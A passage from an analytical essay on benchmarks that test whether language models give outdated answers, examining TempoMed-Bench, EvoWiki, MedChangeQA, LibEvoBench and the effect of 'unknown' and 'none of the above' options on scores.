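The question also tests knowledge of clinical obesity, which the scoring model had left out of the comparison. That model gave the pair the top score because both guidelines define obesity in adults, and it treated the search for clinical obesity as a later, separate step. The question-writing model then made clinical obesity part of the correct option. The second model checked only the pair of recommendations, so it could not catch a problem introduced in writing the question.

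### Conditions for a valid outdated answer

An outdated answer must once have been correct for the case the stem describes. Otherwise, choosing it doesn't suggest that the model learned an old fact. Guan and colleagues report that *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, by Wu, Xu and colleagues, used recommendations that people had written to look outdated. These can show whether a model rejects bad advice, but if no guideline ever contained a recommendation, a model that picks it is probably not recalling an earlier version. A model's summary can also change the meaning of a real old recommendation, so TempoMed-Bench stores the original passages from both guidelines beside the summaries for comparison.

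The outdated answer must also be wrong now, not just less preferred. Ordinary exam questions don't have to meet this standard. The NBME guide gives the example of a man whose limbs grow weaker after a respiratory infection. The best answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, but the other four diagnoses are also possible to some degree. The guide accepts this as long as experts agree on the most likely one. But a partly correct option is a problem when it is meant to reveal outdated knowledge, because a model might choose it for good reasons.

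One of the pairs that Guan and colleagues print carries this risk. It concerns patients with rectal cancer who show no remaining sign of the tumour after initial treatment. A 2021 Spanish guideline reserved "watch-and-wait" (monitoring these patients instead of operating) for clinical trials and individually selected cases. Under the 2025 version, doctors should present it as an option, because the results are comparable to those of surgery. The scoring model gave this pair a 1. But surgery is still acceptable under the new guideline, so a question with "operate" as its outdated answer would have two defensible answers. "Offer watch-and-wait only in trials or to selected patients" would be a better outdated answer, since it contradicts the 2025 advice.

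The writer also has to know when the answer changed to tell which option is correct for a given date. The year in a guideline's name doesn't always show this. For example, the Korean society's 2024 guideline appeared in a journal in 2025. "The guideline issued in 2024" still identifies the right document, but a question about what a doctor should have done in December 2024 might have no clear answer.

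The old answer needs a start date too. In a separate test, Guan and colleagues asked models about the most recent guideline "on or before" each year from 2000 to 2026. They counted "yes" to the old recommendation as correct for every year before the update. But the earliest of the old guidelines in TempoMed-Bench dates from 2001, so no document supports the expected "yes" for 2000, or for any other year before the old guideline came out.

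Finally, the outdated answer should be as specific as the current one. A vaguer answer may still be true. "A Labour politician" fits both Starmer and Burnham, so it can't serve as an outdated answer to the question about the prime minister. If the current answer is more detailed, a model may choose it for that reason alone.

A TempoMed-Bench question about safety checklists for radiotherapy has this second problem. In the stem, a hospital department wants its checklist to fill in treatment values automatically and warn staff when a value is out of range. It also worries that automation will cause new kinds of failure. The current answer offers both features and adds a formal risk analysis. The outdated answer is a basic electronic checklist without them. One of the never-correct distractors automates everything but removes the human check, which makes it easy to reject. A reader who has never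 seen the guideline can therefore find the current answer by matching it to the department's wishes. The prompt included an instruction to write a question whose answer isn't obvious without knowing the update, but the instruction alone did not ensure that.

### Other sources of changed facts

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *EvoWiki*, took their facts from Wikidata, a public database of linked entries such as "Barack Obama, spouse, Michelle Obama". They compared copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024. The earliest date stands for a time before which models should know well-established facts, January 2024 for the models' knowledge cutoff, and May 2024 for the time of the test. This gave them three kinds of fact:

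- Stable facts stayed the same from September 2021 to May 2024.
- Evolved facts were in place before September 2021 and have since changed.
- Uncharted facts first appeared after January 2024.

Only evolved facts can supply an outdated answer. Stable facts have no outdated answer, but they provide a baseline for how much a model knows about things that haven't changed. Uncharted facts are new, so they have no earlier answer.

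How a fact is classified depends on the model's cutoff, so Tang and colleagues made the three dates adjustable. For example, the identity of the British prime minister is an evolved fact for a model with a June 2026 cutoff, but not for one with a November 2026 cutoff, whose training data covers the change.

The questions cover only facts about people, and the relevant Wikipedia page had to mention each answer. For an evolved fact, the newest version of the page had to support the new answer, and the previous version had to lack support for it. This produced 10,264 questions, 3,491 of them about evolved facts. Four computational linguists checked a sample of 180 and gave the answers to evolved questions an average accuracy score of 94.6 out of 100. The likely errors were attributed mainly to noise in Wikidata.

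A changed database entry doesn't always meet the conditions for an outdated answer. If an editor corrects a wrong birthplace, the old entry was never correct. If a second club is added to a footballer's entry, the first may still be a correct answer to "Which club has this person played for?" Comparing copies of the database also shows only that a change was made sometime between them. The first two copies are 28 months apart, so a question about 2022 would need a more exact date.

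EvoWiki also shows that a test can detect outdated answers without offering them as options. Its questions are open, and Tang and colleagues compared the replies with both the latest and the outdated answers. Without any documents to consult, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.0% on simple questions about evolved facts when only the latest answer counted, and 24.6% when outdated answers counted. It scored 31.6% on simple questions about stable facts. Open questions can't steer a model towards an old answer by listing it, but someone has to decide which wordings to accept.

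Two other projects from 2025 also look at medicine. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes built two sets of biomedical questions to test whether models have memorised outdated knowledge. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* is narrower and uses two dated versions of one infectious disease guideline. A specialist can realistically check every change in a single guideline by hand, which would be much harder for TempoMed-Bench, but the results may not carry over to other fields of medicine.

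### When the answer key goes out of date

A benchmark's answer key can also become outdated. A benchmark from 2023 still gives China as the answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?", although India has since overtaken it, so a model that answers "India" gets no credit.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common outdated answers are in five popular benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. They had a language model pick out the questions whose answers can change over time, then used an automated search to find the answers as of July 2025. For these questions alone, between 24.2% and 63.8% of the answers in the keys no longer matched.

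They also tested eight models and counted how often an outdated answer key marked a model's up-to-date answer wrong. This happened on 7.6% to 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five benchmarks.

The figures are approximate. When people checked 105 of the search results, they found about 90% accurate. The highest figure, 63.8%, is especially doubtful. It means that the key and the search results agreed on only 36% of the questions in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Two unrelated lists of yes-or-no answers would typically agree on about half. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the search or the comparison rather than from changes in the world.

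A benchmark's reference texts can become outdated along with its answer key. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, the answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B matched present-day facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the key. With the passages, they matched the key 12.2 points more often than they matched present-day facts.

Multiple-choice questions age worse than open ones because the new correct answer may not be among the options. If Burnham left office, the undated question "Who is prime minister?" might have no correct option, and even a well-informed model could only choose a wrong name or abstain. A distractor that was never correct could also become the current answer, for example if Streeting took over. The benchmark's maintainers therefore have to recheck every option, not just the one in the key.

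A date in the stem prevents most of this. Burnham will always be the correct answer for 1 August 2026, and a new Korean guideline will not change what the 2024 version recommended. But an option labelled "current" can still become outdated, and TempoMed-Bench may already contain such options. Guan and colleagues could use only guidelines with full text in PubMed Central, so they may have missed later versions that societies published elsewhere. Some of the guidelines they treat as up to date are from as early as 2008.

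Updating should therefore be part of a benchmark's design. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, includes governance as one of five stages in its checklist for medical benchmarks. Tang and colleagues can rebuild EvoWiki automatically from newer copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia. A benchmark with outdated answers would benefit from a record of the dates between which each option was correct. When a medical society issues a new guideline, the maintainers can relabel the current answer as outdated and add the new one, and questions about earlier years remain valid.

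## What does it show when a model picks the outdated answer?

If a model names Starmer as prime minister in August 2026, it probably has old information, but it might have guessed or overlooked the date. TempoMed-Bench gives some evidence on how often each happens.

### How the answers divide

Guan and colleagues gave each of 14 models every question three times, with the options in a different order each time, for about 2,160 replies per model. The table shows the percentage of replies of each kind for six of the models. Unreadable replies are those that Guan and colleagues call invalid, and the last column gives outdated choices as a share of all wrong choices.

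| Model | Current answer | Outdated answer | Never-correct (both together) | Unreadable | "Unknown" | Outdated share of wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69 | 15.05 | 2.87 | 8.89 | 2.50 | 84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11 | 16.85 | 3.06 | 8.98 | 0.00 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 44.95 | 7.59 | 1.67 | 9.12 | 36.67 | 82 |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.68 | 15.58 | 6.33 | 0.05 | 24.36 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.92 | 25.29 | 14.01 | 0.18 | 5.59 | 64 |
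| Gemma-3-4B | 58.16 | 22.65 | 18.82 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 55 |

If every wrong choice were a blind guess, the outdated answer would get a third of them. Across the 14 models, it got between 55% and 85%. So something draws models to the old recommendation, or at least away from the other two wrong options, which were never correct.

Small models chose the never-correct distractors much more often than large ones did. Guan and colleagues suggest that the small models may have learned something that matches neither version of the guideline, but guessing would produce the same pattern.

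### How much of it is guessing?

Guan and colleagues report only these percentages, but the never-correct distractors allow a rough estimate of guessing. Suppose that a model picks a never-correct distractor only when it guesses blindly, and that blind guesses spread evenly over the four substantive options. Then blind guesses land on each option at half the never-correct rate.

For GPT-5, that share is 2.87/2, or about 1.4%. Subtracting it leaves 69% of replies in which the model chose the current answer for some reason other than blind guessing, and 14% in which it chose the outdated one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share is 7.0%, which leaves 48% for the current answer and 18% for the outdated one. By this estimate, GPT-5 guessed blindly in about 6% of its replies and Llama in 28%. The gap between Llama's rate of outdated answers and GPT-5's falls from 10 percentage points in the raw figures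 to less than 5.

The assumption that models guess evenly is doubtful, though. In Li and Goyal's experiment with invented news, when the old fact was an option, the untrained Llama model chose one of the two never-correct distractors 6.0% of the time and the new fact 1.0% of the time. The same calculation would put the share of questions on which the model recognised the new fact at −2%.

Testing researchers have models that work without the assumption. Fei and colleagues based their analysis of wrong answers on the nominal response model, which Bock introduced in the 1972 paper *Estimating item parameters and latent ability*. In this model, the chance of choosing option *k* is proportional to its weight, *w*ₖ = exp(*a*ₖθ + *c*ₖ), where *a*ₖ is the option's slope, *c*ₖ is its baseline attractiveness and θ is the test-taker's ability.

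Bock applied the model to 20 vocabulary questions. Considering which wrong option people chose, not just that they were wrong, made the ability estimates much more precise for people below the median. It made little difference above the median, presumably because those people chose few wrong options.

Bock's model has no place for guessing. As ability falls, the option with the lowest slope outweighs all the others, so the model predicts that the very weakest test-takers nearly all choose the same option. A later version, from the 1980s, adds a hidden "don't know" group with its own weight, *w*₀. Members of this group still have to choose something, and a share *d*ₖ of them picks option *k*:

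P(*k*) = (*w*ₖ + *d*ₖ*w*₀)/(*w*₀ + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₘ)

The shares *d*ₖ add up to 1 but needn't be equal, so people's answers can show how they guess. Sadler's analysis of the astronomy test used the same approach.

De Ayala (2009), in *Application of the MC Model to a Science Test, MMLE, MULTILOG*, fitted this version to 1,799 people's answers to four physical science questions. On one question, about 24% of the people belonged to the "don't know" group. An estimated 24%, 29%, 4% and 43% of that group chose each of the four options. The correct option was chosen by 29%, so these people chose one wrong answer more often than the right one.

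Such a pattern would make the estimate for TempoMed-Bench badly wrong. Suppose the option with 43% were the outdated answer, and those with 24% and 4% were the never-correct distractors. The estimated guessing rate would then be 14% per option, and the other 29 points of outdated choices would count as more than guessing, although none of these people knew anything. However, de Ayala's example is only modest evidence that people guess unevenly. The differences on this question are more than three standard errors, but over all four questions the extra parameters did not improve the fit significantly over Bock's model.

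Applying the hidden group to TempoMed-Bench would take far more than 14 models, since every four-option question adds 11 parameters. A simpler check would be to report the two never-correct distractors separately. Guan and colleagues give only their sum. If one distractor accounted for nearly all of that sum, it would be implausible that models guess evenly among the options.

Partial knowledge is a bigger problem than uneven guessing. In *The Nedelsky model for multiple choice items* (2003), test-takers rule out the options they recognise as wrong and guess at random among the rest. A language model that rules out both never-correct distractors and guesses at random between the current and outdated answers will choose the outdated one half the time, but the amount of guessing estimated from its never-correct rate will be zero.

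TempoMed-Bench's question about radiotherapy checklists has two distractors that were never correct. One removes the human check and the other keeps the paper checklists that the department is replacing, so a model can easily dismiss both without knowing the 2023 guideline.

In the extreme case, every outdated choice comes from such a coin toss, and an equal number of current choices are lucky guesses. GPT-5 would then have known the current answer in 70.69 − 15.05, or about 56%, of its replies, and Llama in about 30%. So depending on how the models guess, the share of replies in which the model knew the current answer is between 56% and 69% for GPT-5 and between 30% and 48% for Llama. The share of GPT-5's replies that reflect a firm outdated belief could be anywhere from zero to 14%.

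### When there are only three answers to choose from

Even this rough estimate requires distractors that were never correct. Vladika and colleagues built MedChangeQA from systematic reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that gathers and weighs the studies on a medical question. The dataset contains 512 questions on which Cochrane's conclusion changed. One asks whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the evidence was insufficient, but by 2019 it supported a benefit that may be small.

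A model must give each question one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. The last is a claim about the state of medical research, so it isn't an "unknown" option. The eight models Vladika and colleagues tested gave the outdated verdict on 32.0% to 40.6% of the questions.

Blind guessing among three verdicts would pick the outdated answer 33.3% of the time, with a standard error of about 2 points. The results for OLMo 2 (32.0%) and Llama 3.3 (32.2%) are therefore consistent with chance. DeepSeek-V3 (40.6%) and GPT-4o (39.4%) are clearly above it, but not necessarily because they recalled old reviews. "Not enough information" was the old verdict on 237 of the 512 questions and is the new one on only 160. A program that always gave this verdict would give the outdated answer on 46% of the questions, more than any of the models.

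Vladika and colleagues also scored each model separately against the old and new verdicts, using the macro-averaged F1 score, which gives the three verdicts equal weight. Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts, by up to 4.8 points. The program that always answers "not enough information" would score 21.1 against the old verdicts and 15.9 against the new ones, a difference of 5.2 points. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the new verdicts.

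The team acknowledges that a model can pick an old verdict by reasoning badly or misreading the question. They read many of the models' explanations and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. Models often cited reviews many years old. These explanations are better evidence of outdated knowledge than the percentages, although the team gives no count.

### What a year swap can separate

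Even a firm preference for the outdated answer can have several causes. The model may never have learned the update. It may have learned both versions and recalled the older one more readily. Or it may have ignored the year in the question stem and given whichever version it recalled first.

A year swap, like the one that made the outdated answer to the obesity question correct, helps to tell these apart. If a guideline changed between 2022 and 2024, a model can respond to the two questions in four main ways:

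| Answer for 2024 | Answer for 2022 | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| New recommendation | Old recommendation | Learned both and used the year |
| New recommendation | New recommendation | Never learned the old one, or ignored the year |
| Old recommendation | Old recommendation | Never learned the update, or ignored the year |
| Old recommendation | New recommendation | Confused the dates, or guessed |

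A model that gives the old recommendation both times may still know the new one. A researcher could test this by removing the old recommendation from the options, as Li and Goyal did with their old facts. If the model then reliably picks the new recommendation from equally plausible options, it has probably learned the new one.

Guan and colleagues ran the year swap on TempoMed-Bench. The models' accuracy on the older guidelines was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the newer ones. GPT-5 answered 37.73% of the questions on older guidelines correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 27.35% correctly, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

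GPT-4.1 wasn't guessing blindly, however. To see what the year did, one has to compare how often a model chose the old recommendation when the stem named the older year, where it is correct, and when the stem named the newer year, where it is outdated. The two percentages must have the same base. Guan and colleagues give GPT-5's accuracy on the newer guidelines as 70.69% in one table and 79.7% in another. The higher figure is its accuracy on attempts, which leaves out abstentions and unreadable replies: 70.69/(70.69 + 15.05 + 2.87) is 79.8%, the same apart from rounding. On this base, the comparison looks like this:

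| Chose the old recommendation | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| When the stem named the newer year | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| When the stem named the older year | 37.7% | 27.4% |
| Difference in percentage points | 20.7 | 8.8 |

Guan and colleagues don't say whether the older-year figures are percentages of all replies. If they are, they should be compared with newer-year figures of 15.05% and 16.85%, and the differences grow to 22.7 and 10.5 points. Either way, both models reacted to the year, GPT-5 about twice as strongly.

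If the figures cover the same questions, the totals also imply that GPT-5 got both years right on 18% to 38% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 5% to 27%. GPT-5 gave the right answer for the newer year and a wrong one for the older year on at least 42%. Publishing the pairs of answers would give exact figures.

Guan and colleagues think the results suggest that models may forget older knowledge during training. But the same results would appear if a model had never learned the older version, or had learned both but gave too little weight to the year. The questions may also favour the new recommendation. The swap changes only the year, so the radiotherapy department still asks for the automation that only the newer guideline recommends. A model that follows the department's wishes therefore gets the older-year question wrong.

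### Cases where models do follow the date

Models can answer as of a given date much better when they know both the older and the current fact well. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether instructions can make a model answer as if its training had ended earlier. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 1956 should say that women may not compete in Olympic shooting events. On 675 factual questions, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time.

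These questions were much easier than those in TempoMed-Bench. They concerned major changes in the world since 1960, and the researchers dropped any question if three other models all failed to give the expected answer. There were also only two options, so any model that changed its answer switched to the older one. The models did far worse when they had to work out the consequences of not knowing something. For example, a model asked for the year of the Tokyo Olympics with a cutoff in 2018 should answer 2020, because nobody could foresee the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021. The success rate on such questions was about 19%, although it was about 50% for OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers.

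The models probably did poorly on older guidelines because they often lacked the older recommendation or did not connect it with a particular year. These results don't show that language models can't use a date.

Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the only problem, because models still made many errors when given search tools. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical search tools, and its accuracy rose from 37.73% to 51.87% on the older guidelines and from 79.7% to 85.3% on the newer ones. With the same tools, GPT-4.1 gained only 3.6 points on the older guidelines and lost 1.2 on the newer ones. Biomni, a biomedical research agent, raised GPT-5's accuracy on the older guidelines to 43.62% but lowered it on the newer ones to 76.55%.

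Guan and colleagues blame conflicting search results. In the example they print, a model searches for the 2022 Spanish guideline on a type of digestive tract tumour, finds it, reads other documents too, and still answers wrongly. But in the printed record, the model retrieves only the guideline's abstract, which doesn't mention the follow-up schedule it was searching for, so it may never have seen the recommendation. Access to a search tool rules out the explanation that a model never learned the current answer only if the search returns the relevant passage.

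### One question for every year

To test whether a model knows when a recommendation changed, which questions about only two dates can't show, Guan and colleagues asked about every year from 2000 to 2026. They used only guidelines with exactly two versions, and the model could accept a recommendation, reject it or answer "I do not know". Each pair of recommendations required 54 questions, one for each recommendation in each of the 27 years.

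An ideal model would accept the old recommendation and reject the new one until the year of the update, then do the reverse. Guan and colleagues sorted the actual answers into the patterns below. The percentages fit a sample of 55 pairs, so each pair counts for about 1.8 percentage points.

| Pattern (% of pairs) | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.1-8B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at the right year | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
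| Switches at a wrong year | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts only the new recommendation in all years | 12.7 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 9.1 |
| Accepts only the old recommendation in all years | 0 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Accepts both in all years | 0 | 5.5 | 14.5 | 52.7 |
| Rejects both in all years | 0 | 0 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| None of these | 78.2 | 63.6 | 49.1 | 34.5 |

GPT-5 got the whole pattern right for only two pairs, and Llama got it right for none. Guan and colleagues label the last row "inconsistency", and by that measure MedGemma-4B is the best of the four models and GPT-5 is the worst. But MedGemma-4B was consistent mainly because it answered yes to everything in over half the pairs, which requires no knowledge of medicine or dates.

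The test is also very strict. A model with a 95% chance of getting each of the 54 answers right, and with independent errors, would produce a perfect pattern for only 6% of the pairs. Guan and colleagues don't state how many stray answers they tolerated.

Some of the answers that break the pattern may be better than the expected ones, because the expected answer to the old recommendation is "yes" even for years before the old guideline existed. A model that answers "no" or "I do not know" for those years would probably count as inconsistent. A fairer test would start each pair in the year of its older guideline and report the share of correct years.

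The third row of the table is the most informative about outdated answers. A model that accepts only the new recommendation, even for years before anyone had made it, would do well on the ordinary version of TempoMed-Bench and fail the year swap. GPT-4.1 and Llama both did this for 12 of the 55 pairs. They did the opposite, accepting the old recommendation throughout, for only three or four pairs.

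### Software versions instead of years

Code can also become outdated. Programs rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. A new version of a library may rename a function or change its parameters (the values a program passes to it), so code written for one version can fail with another. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries.

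In one task, a model is given real code with a function call missing and has to name the function. Adding a description of what the function does raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but adding a line with the library version brought no further gain. On PyTorch functions that had changed between versions, GPT-5 scored 66.4% without the version and 66.7% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.2% and 77.1%. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that most models are "version-oblivious".

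This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the version was rarely the problem. With the version stated, only 0.9% of GPT-5's answers named a function from another version of the library. Far more named a real function that didn't fit (18.7%) or one that had never existed (13.2%). The first category resembles an outdated answer, and the other two resemble wrong answers that aren't outdated. Researchers need to separate these errors because a model can do badly on questions about things that change without giving outdated answers.

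Cipollone and colleagues reply that the models fall back on common functions that exist in most versions, which hides their ignorance of the differences. Support comes from a harder task, in which the model has to list all of a function's parameters given only its name and a library version. For functions whose parameters had changed, generally 6% to 14% of the parameters that models listed belonged to a version other than the one named in the question. Another 7% to 42% had never belonged to the function.

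A parameter from another version may come from a later version than the one in the question, so it isn't necessarily outdated. The same is true of the year swap, where the wrong answer for 2022 is often the one from 2024. An answer that is too new is as wrong as an outdated one for a programmer who maintains older software or a doctor reading an old medical record.

### Outdated before the cutoff, or only since?

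Whether an outdated answer counts against a model depends on when the fact changed. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, sorted wrong answers by the model's knowledge cutoff. They used Wikidata to find out who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company at each date. This gave them 3,511 questions, each with a year between 2010 and 2026, about 1,342 such positions. The models answered in their own words, without options.

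Suppose that A coached a team until 2020, B until 2023 and C since then, and that the question asks about 2026. What a wrong answer means depends on the cutoff:

- If the cutoff is in 2022, the model could not have learned about C. Answering B is "obsolete-current", because B was still the coach when the training data ended.
- With the same cutoff, answering A is "stale recall", because A had already left by then.
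- Naming D, who never coached the team, is "confabulation".
- If the cutoff is in 2024, the model had a chance to learn about C, and answering A or B is an "anachronism".

An outdated answer is the best that the training data allowed only if it is obsolete-current, meaning that it names whoever held the position at the training cutoff. For positions that had changed hands since the cutoff, the six models gave 396 obsolete-current answers and 454 stale-recall answers, which name someone who had already left by then. The cutoff explains why the models didn't know the latest holder, but it doesn't explain why more than half of their outdated answers also missed the person who held the position at the cutoff.

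Anachronisms were also common, at 130 to 545 per model. But not all of these are outdated answers. The questions go back to 2010, so a model asked about 2014 may have named someone who took over in 2018.

Outdated answers were less dominant here than on TempoMed-Bench. Of the wrong answers about positions that had changed since the cutoff, 2,139 were confabulations and 850 were outdated. Llama-3.1-8B, which was tested in both studies, named a former holder in 32% of such errors when answering in its own words, while 64% of its wrong choices on TempoMed-Bench were outdated answers. The two studies cover very different subjects, and Elbadry and colleagues warn that some unmatched names may come from gaps in Wikidata or from spelling variants. Still, we would expect this gap if listing an old answer among the options makes a model more likely to give it.

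Elbadry and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to tell outdated answers from confabulations. Given one answer of each kind, it identified which was which 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. This suggests that the two differ inside the model, which supports treating an outdated answer as a distinct kind of error. But models probably recall former coaches of famous clubs and invent coaches for obscure ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise how well known the subject is.

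The models were often confident in their outdated answers, so uncertainty is a poor way to detect them. A filter that flagged the most uncertain fifth of answers missed 55% of the outdated ones, and 31% of the outdated answers were less uncertain than the median correct answer.

TempoMed-Bench could use the same classification, because it records the years of both guidelines. Guan and colleagues mark each model's cutoff on their graphs of accuracy by year, but they don't classify the outdated choices this way.

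### Why a model may miss a change that came before its cutoff

The gradual decline on those graphs contrasts with the results for news events. In *LLMLagBench*, which uses 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, xAI's Grok 4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 points on events up to November 2024. It declined to answer 77% of the questions about events from January 2025 on.

The difference may come from the kind of question. *LLMLagBench* removed questions that a model could answer without having read the news. A new medical recommendation, by contrast, usually rests on earlier studies, so a model may favour it before the guideline appears. A model can also pick the recommendation from a list by ruling out the other options. Both would make a drop at the cutoff less sharp.

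They would not explain a decline that begins years before it. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines are rarer in training text, and Vladika and colleagues found some support for this in another body of medical literature. They searched Dolma, the open training text of the OLMo 2 model, for the title of every Cochrane review in their larger set of 16,501 questions. The titles of older reviews tended to appear more often. The count covers only titles, so it doesn't measure how often the text repeats each conclusion.

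Another possibility is that the questions about newer guidelines are harder. TempoMed-Bench can't rule this out because it contains only recommendations that changed. Unchanged recommendations from the same guidelines would serve as a baseline.

*LibEvoBench* has such a baseline in the functions that stayed the same, for which accuracy was nearly flat from the oldest library version to the newest. For functions that had changed, accuracy fell towards the newest versions, and Cipollone and colleagues found that closeness to the models' cutoffs didn't explain the fall. When they let three of the models reason before answering questions about PyTorch, all scores rose, but the gap between changed and unchanged functions still widened at the same rate. Larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored higher than smaller ones, but their accuracy fell just as steadily.

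Newer models did better. Of the 13 models, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the smallest gap between changed and unchanged functions. It may also choose fewer outdated guidelines than GPT-5, but Guan and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.5.

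## Does an "unknown" option reveal uncertainty or produce it?

On TempoMed-Bench, Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose "I do not know the answer" in 36.67% of its replies, while GPT-4.1 never chose it. GPT-4o may have known fewer of the guidelines, or it may have known about as many as GPT-4.1 and chosen the option because it was available. Telling these explanations apart requires asking the same questions with and without the option. Researchers have done this with other models, and the results depend heavily on what the option means.

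### Three meanings of "unknown"

Benchmarks word the "unknown" option in ways that differ in meaning. The table applies three of these wordings to the question of who was prime minister on 1 August 2026, with Burnham among the options.

| Option | What it claims | Is it true here? |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Whoever is answering lacks the answer | Yes, for a model whose training data ended in June 2026 |
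| "This cannot be determined" | The available information doesn't settle the question | No, because public records name the office-holder |
| "None of the above" | Every other listed answer is wrong | No, but it would be if another name replaced Burnham's |

An answer key can mark the last two claims right or wrong, but not "I don't know", because that may be true of one model and false of another.

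Guan's team followed the example of Abstain-QA, a benchmark whose added option combined two of these meanings. For *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues assembled 2,900 questions, writing 900 themselves and adapting the rest from two existing benchmarks. Each question had five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the Above". On half the questions, they replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, which made the merged option correct. A model could get these questions right whether it had learned the missing answer or nothing about the subject.

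The results suggest that the merged option mainly meant "none of the above". With a plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo chose it on 83.6% of the altered questions about simple facts, such as a person's occupation or a work's composer, but on only 32.8% of those about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. It chose the option less often for music even though it knew far less about the subject. When the correct answer was on the list, it got 91.2% of the simple facts right and 48.0% of the music questions.

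The published rates also imply that GPT-4 Turbo chose the merged option about 8% of the time on both subjects when the correct answer was listed. On the music questions, it chose a wrong answer 44% of the time. So it seems to have used the option mostly to reject lists it could identify as wrong, and only rarely when it couldn't identify the correct answer.

Instructions can separate the two meanings even when the label stays the same. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses the answer "ABSTAIN" throughout, but tells models in one condition to give it when they are unsure and in another when none of the choices is correct. TempoMed-Bench separates the meanings more simply, because its option refers only to not knowing and the correct answer is always among the choices.

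"Unknown" is the correct answer to half the questions in BBQ, a test of social bias by Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021). In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organised a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The options are the two people and "unknown". Since the text doesn't say, "unknown" is right, and a model that picks the older person is relying on a stereotype. A longer version of the text adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember some members' names, which makes "unknown" wrong.

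Parrish and colleagues used ten wordings for the option, including "not known" and "cannot be determined", so that the results wouldn't depend on one word. The paired texts are the more important safeguard, because they would expose a model that always chose "unknown". It would get every short text right and every longer one wrong.

### When the right answer is missing

Two studies measured how "none of the above" affects scores. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. When "none of the above" replaced the correct answer, scores dropped by 30–50% (Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 90.1% to 60.3%). When it replaced a wrong answer, scores changed little. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, replaced a randomly chosen option, sometimes the correct one, with "none of the above", and the scores of 18 models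 fell by 12.1 points on average.

Newer models vary widely in how often they reject all the listed answers. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested eleven models on questions without a correct option and allowed them to answer "none". Depending on the model, they chose a listed answer on 12% to 97.5% of the questions.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the wordings directly by replacing the correct diagnosis in difficult clinical cases with one of three phrases. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" in over 50% of cases, "I don't know" in 25% and "I need assistance" in 20%. The phrases ranked in the same order for most of the 17 models tested.

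Guo and colleagues treat the phrases as different ways of doing the same thing and interpret the falling rates as a lack of humility. But if a model works out the correct diagnosis and it isn't on the list, "None of the Above" is true and "I don't know" is false. Some of the drop from 50% to 25% may therefore be correct use of language. The wrong diagnoses that GPT-5.2 chose in the remaining cases are a clearer sign of overconfidence.

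### Adding "Unknown" to questions that have an answer

The most detailed study of whether the option itself causes abstention is *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* by Ling, Liu and colleagues (first posted July 2025, revised October 2026). They asked three commercial models the same questions with and without "Unknown" as an extra option.

Two of the datasets, FLD and FOLIO, consist of logic problems. Each FLD problem gives a list of artificial facts and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true or false, which can take up to 20 steps of deduction. FOLIO is similar but uses shorter chains of reasoning in natural language. From each of these datasets, the team took 250 problems whose answer was "true" and 250 whose answer was "false", so "Unknown" was never correct. They also took 500 questions from each of four ordinary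 four-option benchmarks. The table gives accuracy without and with the extra option, with the percentage of "Unknown" answers in brackets.

| Questions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLD (true/false) | 78.4 → 53.0 (42.4) | 61.9 → 23.2 (69.4) | 76.5 → 54.1 (38.6) |
| FOLIO (true/false) | 87.0 → 75.4 (19.4) | 84.2 → 72.0 (22.2) | 88.0 → 79.2 (15.4) |
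| ARC (school science) | 98.4 → 98.8 (0.2) | 93.8 → 94.0 (1.0) | 98.8 → 98.0 (0.2) |
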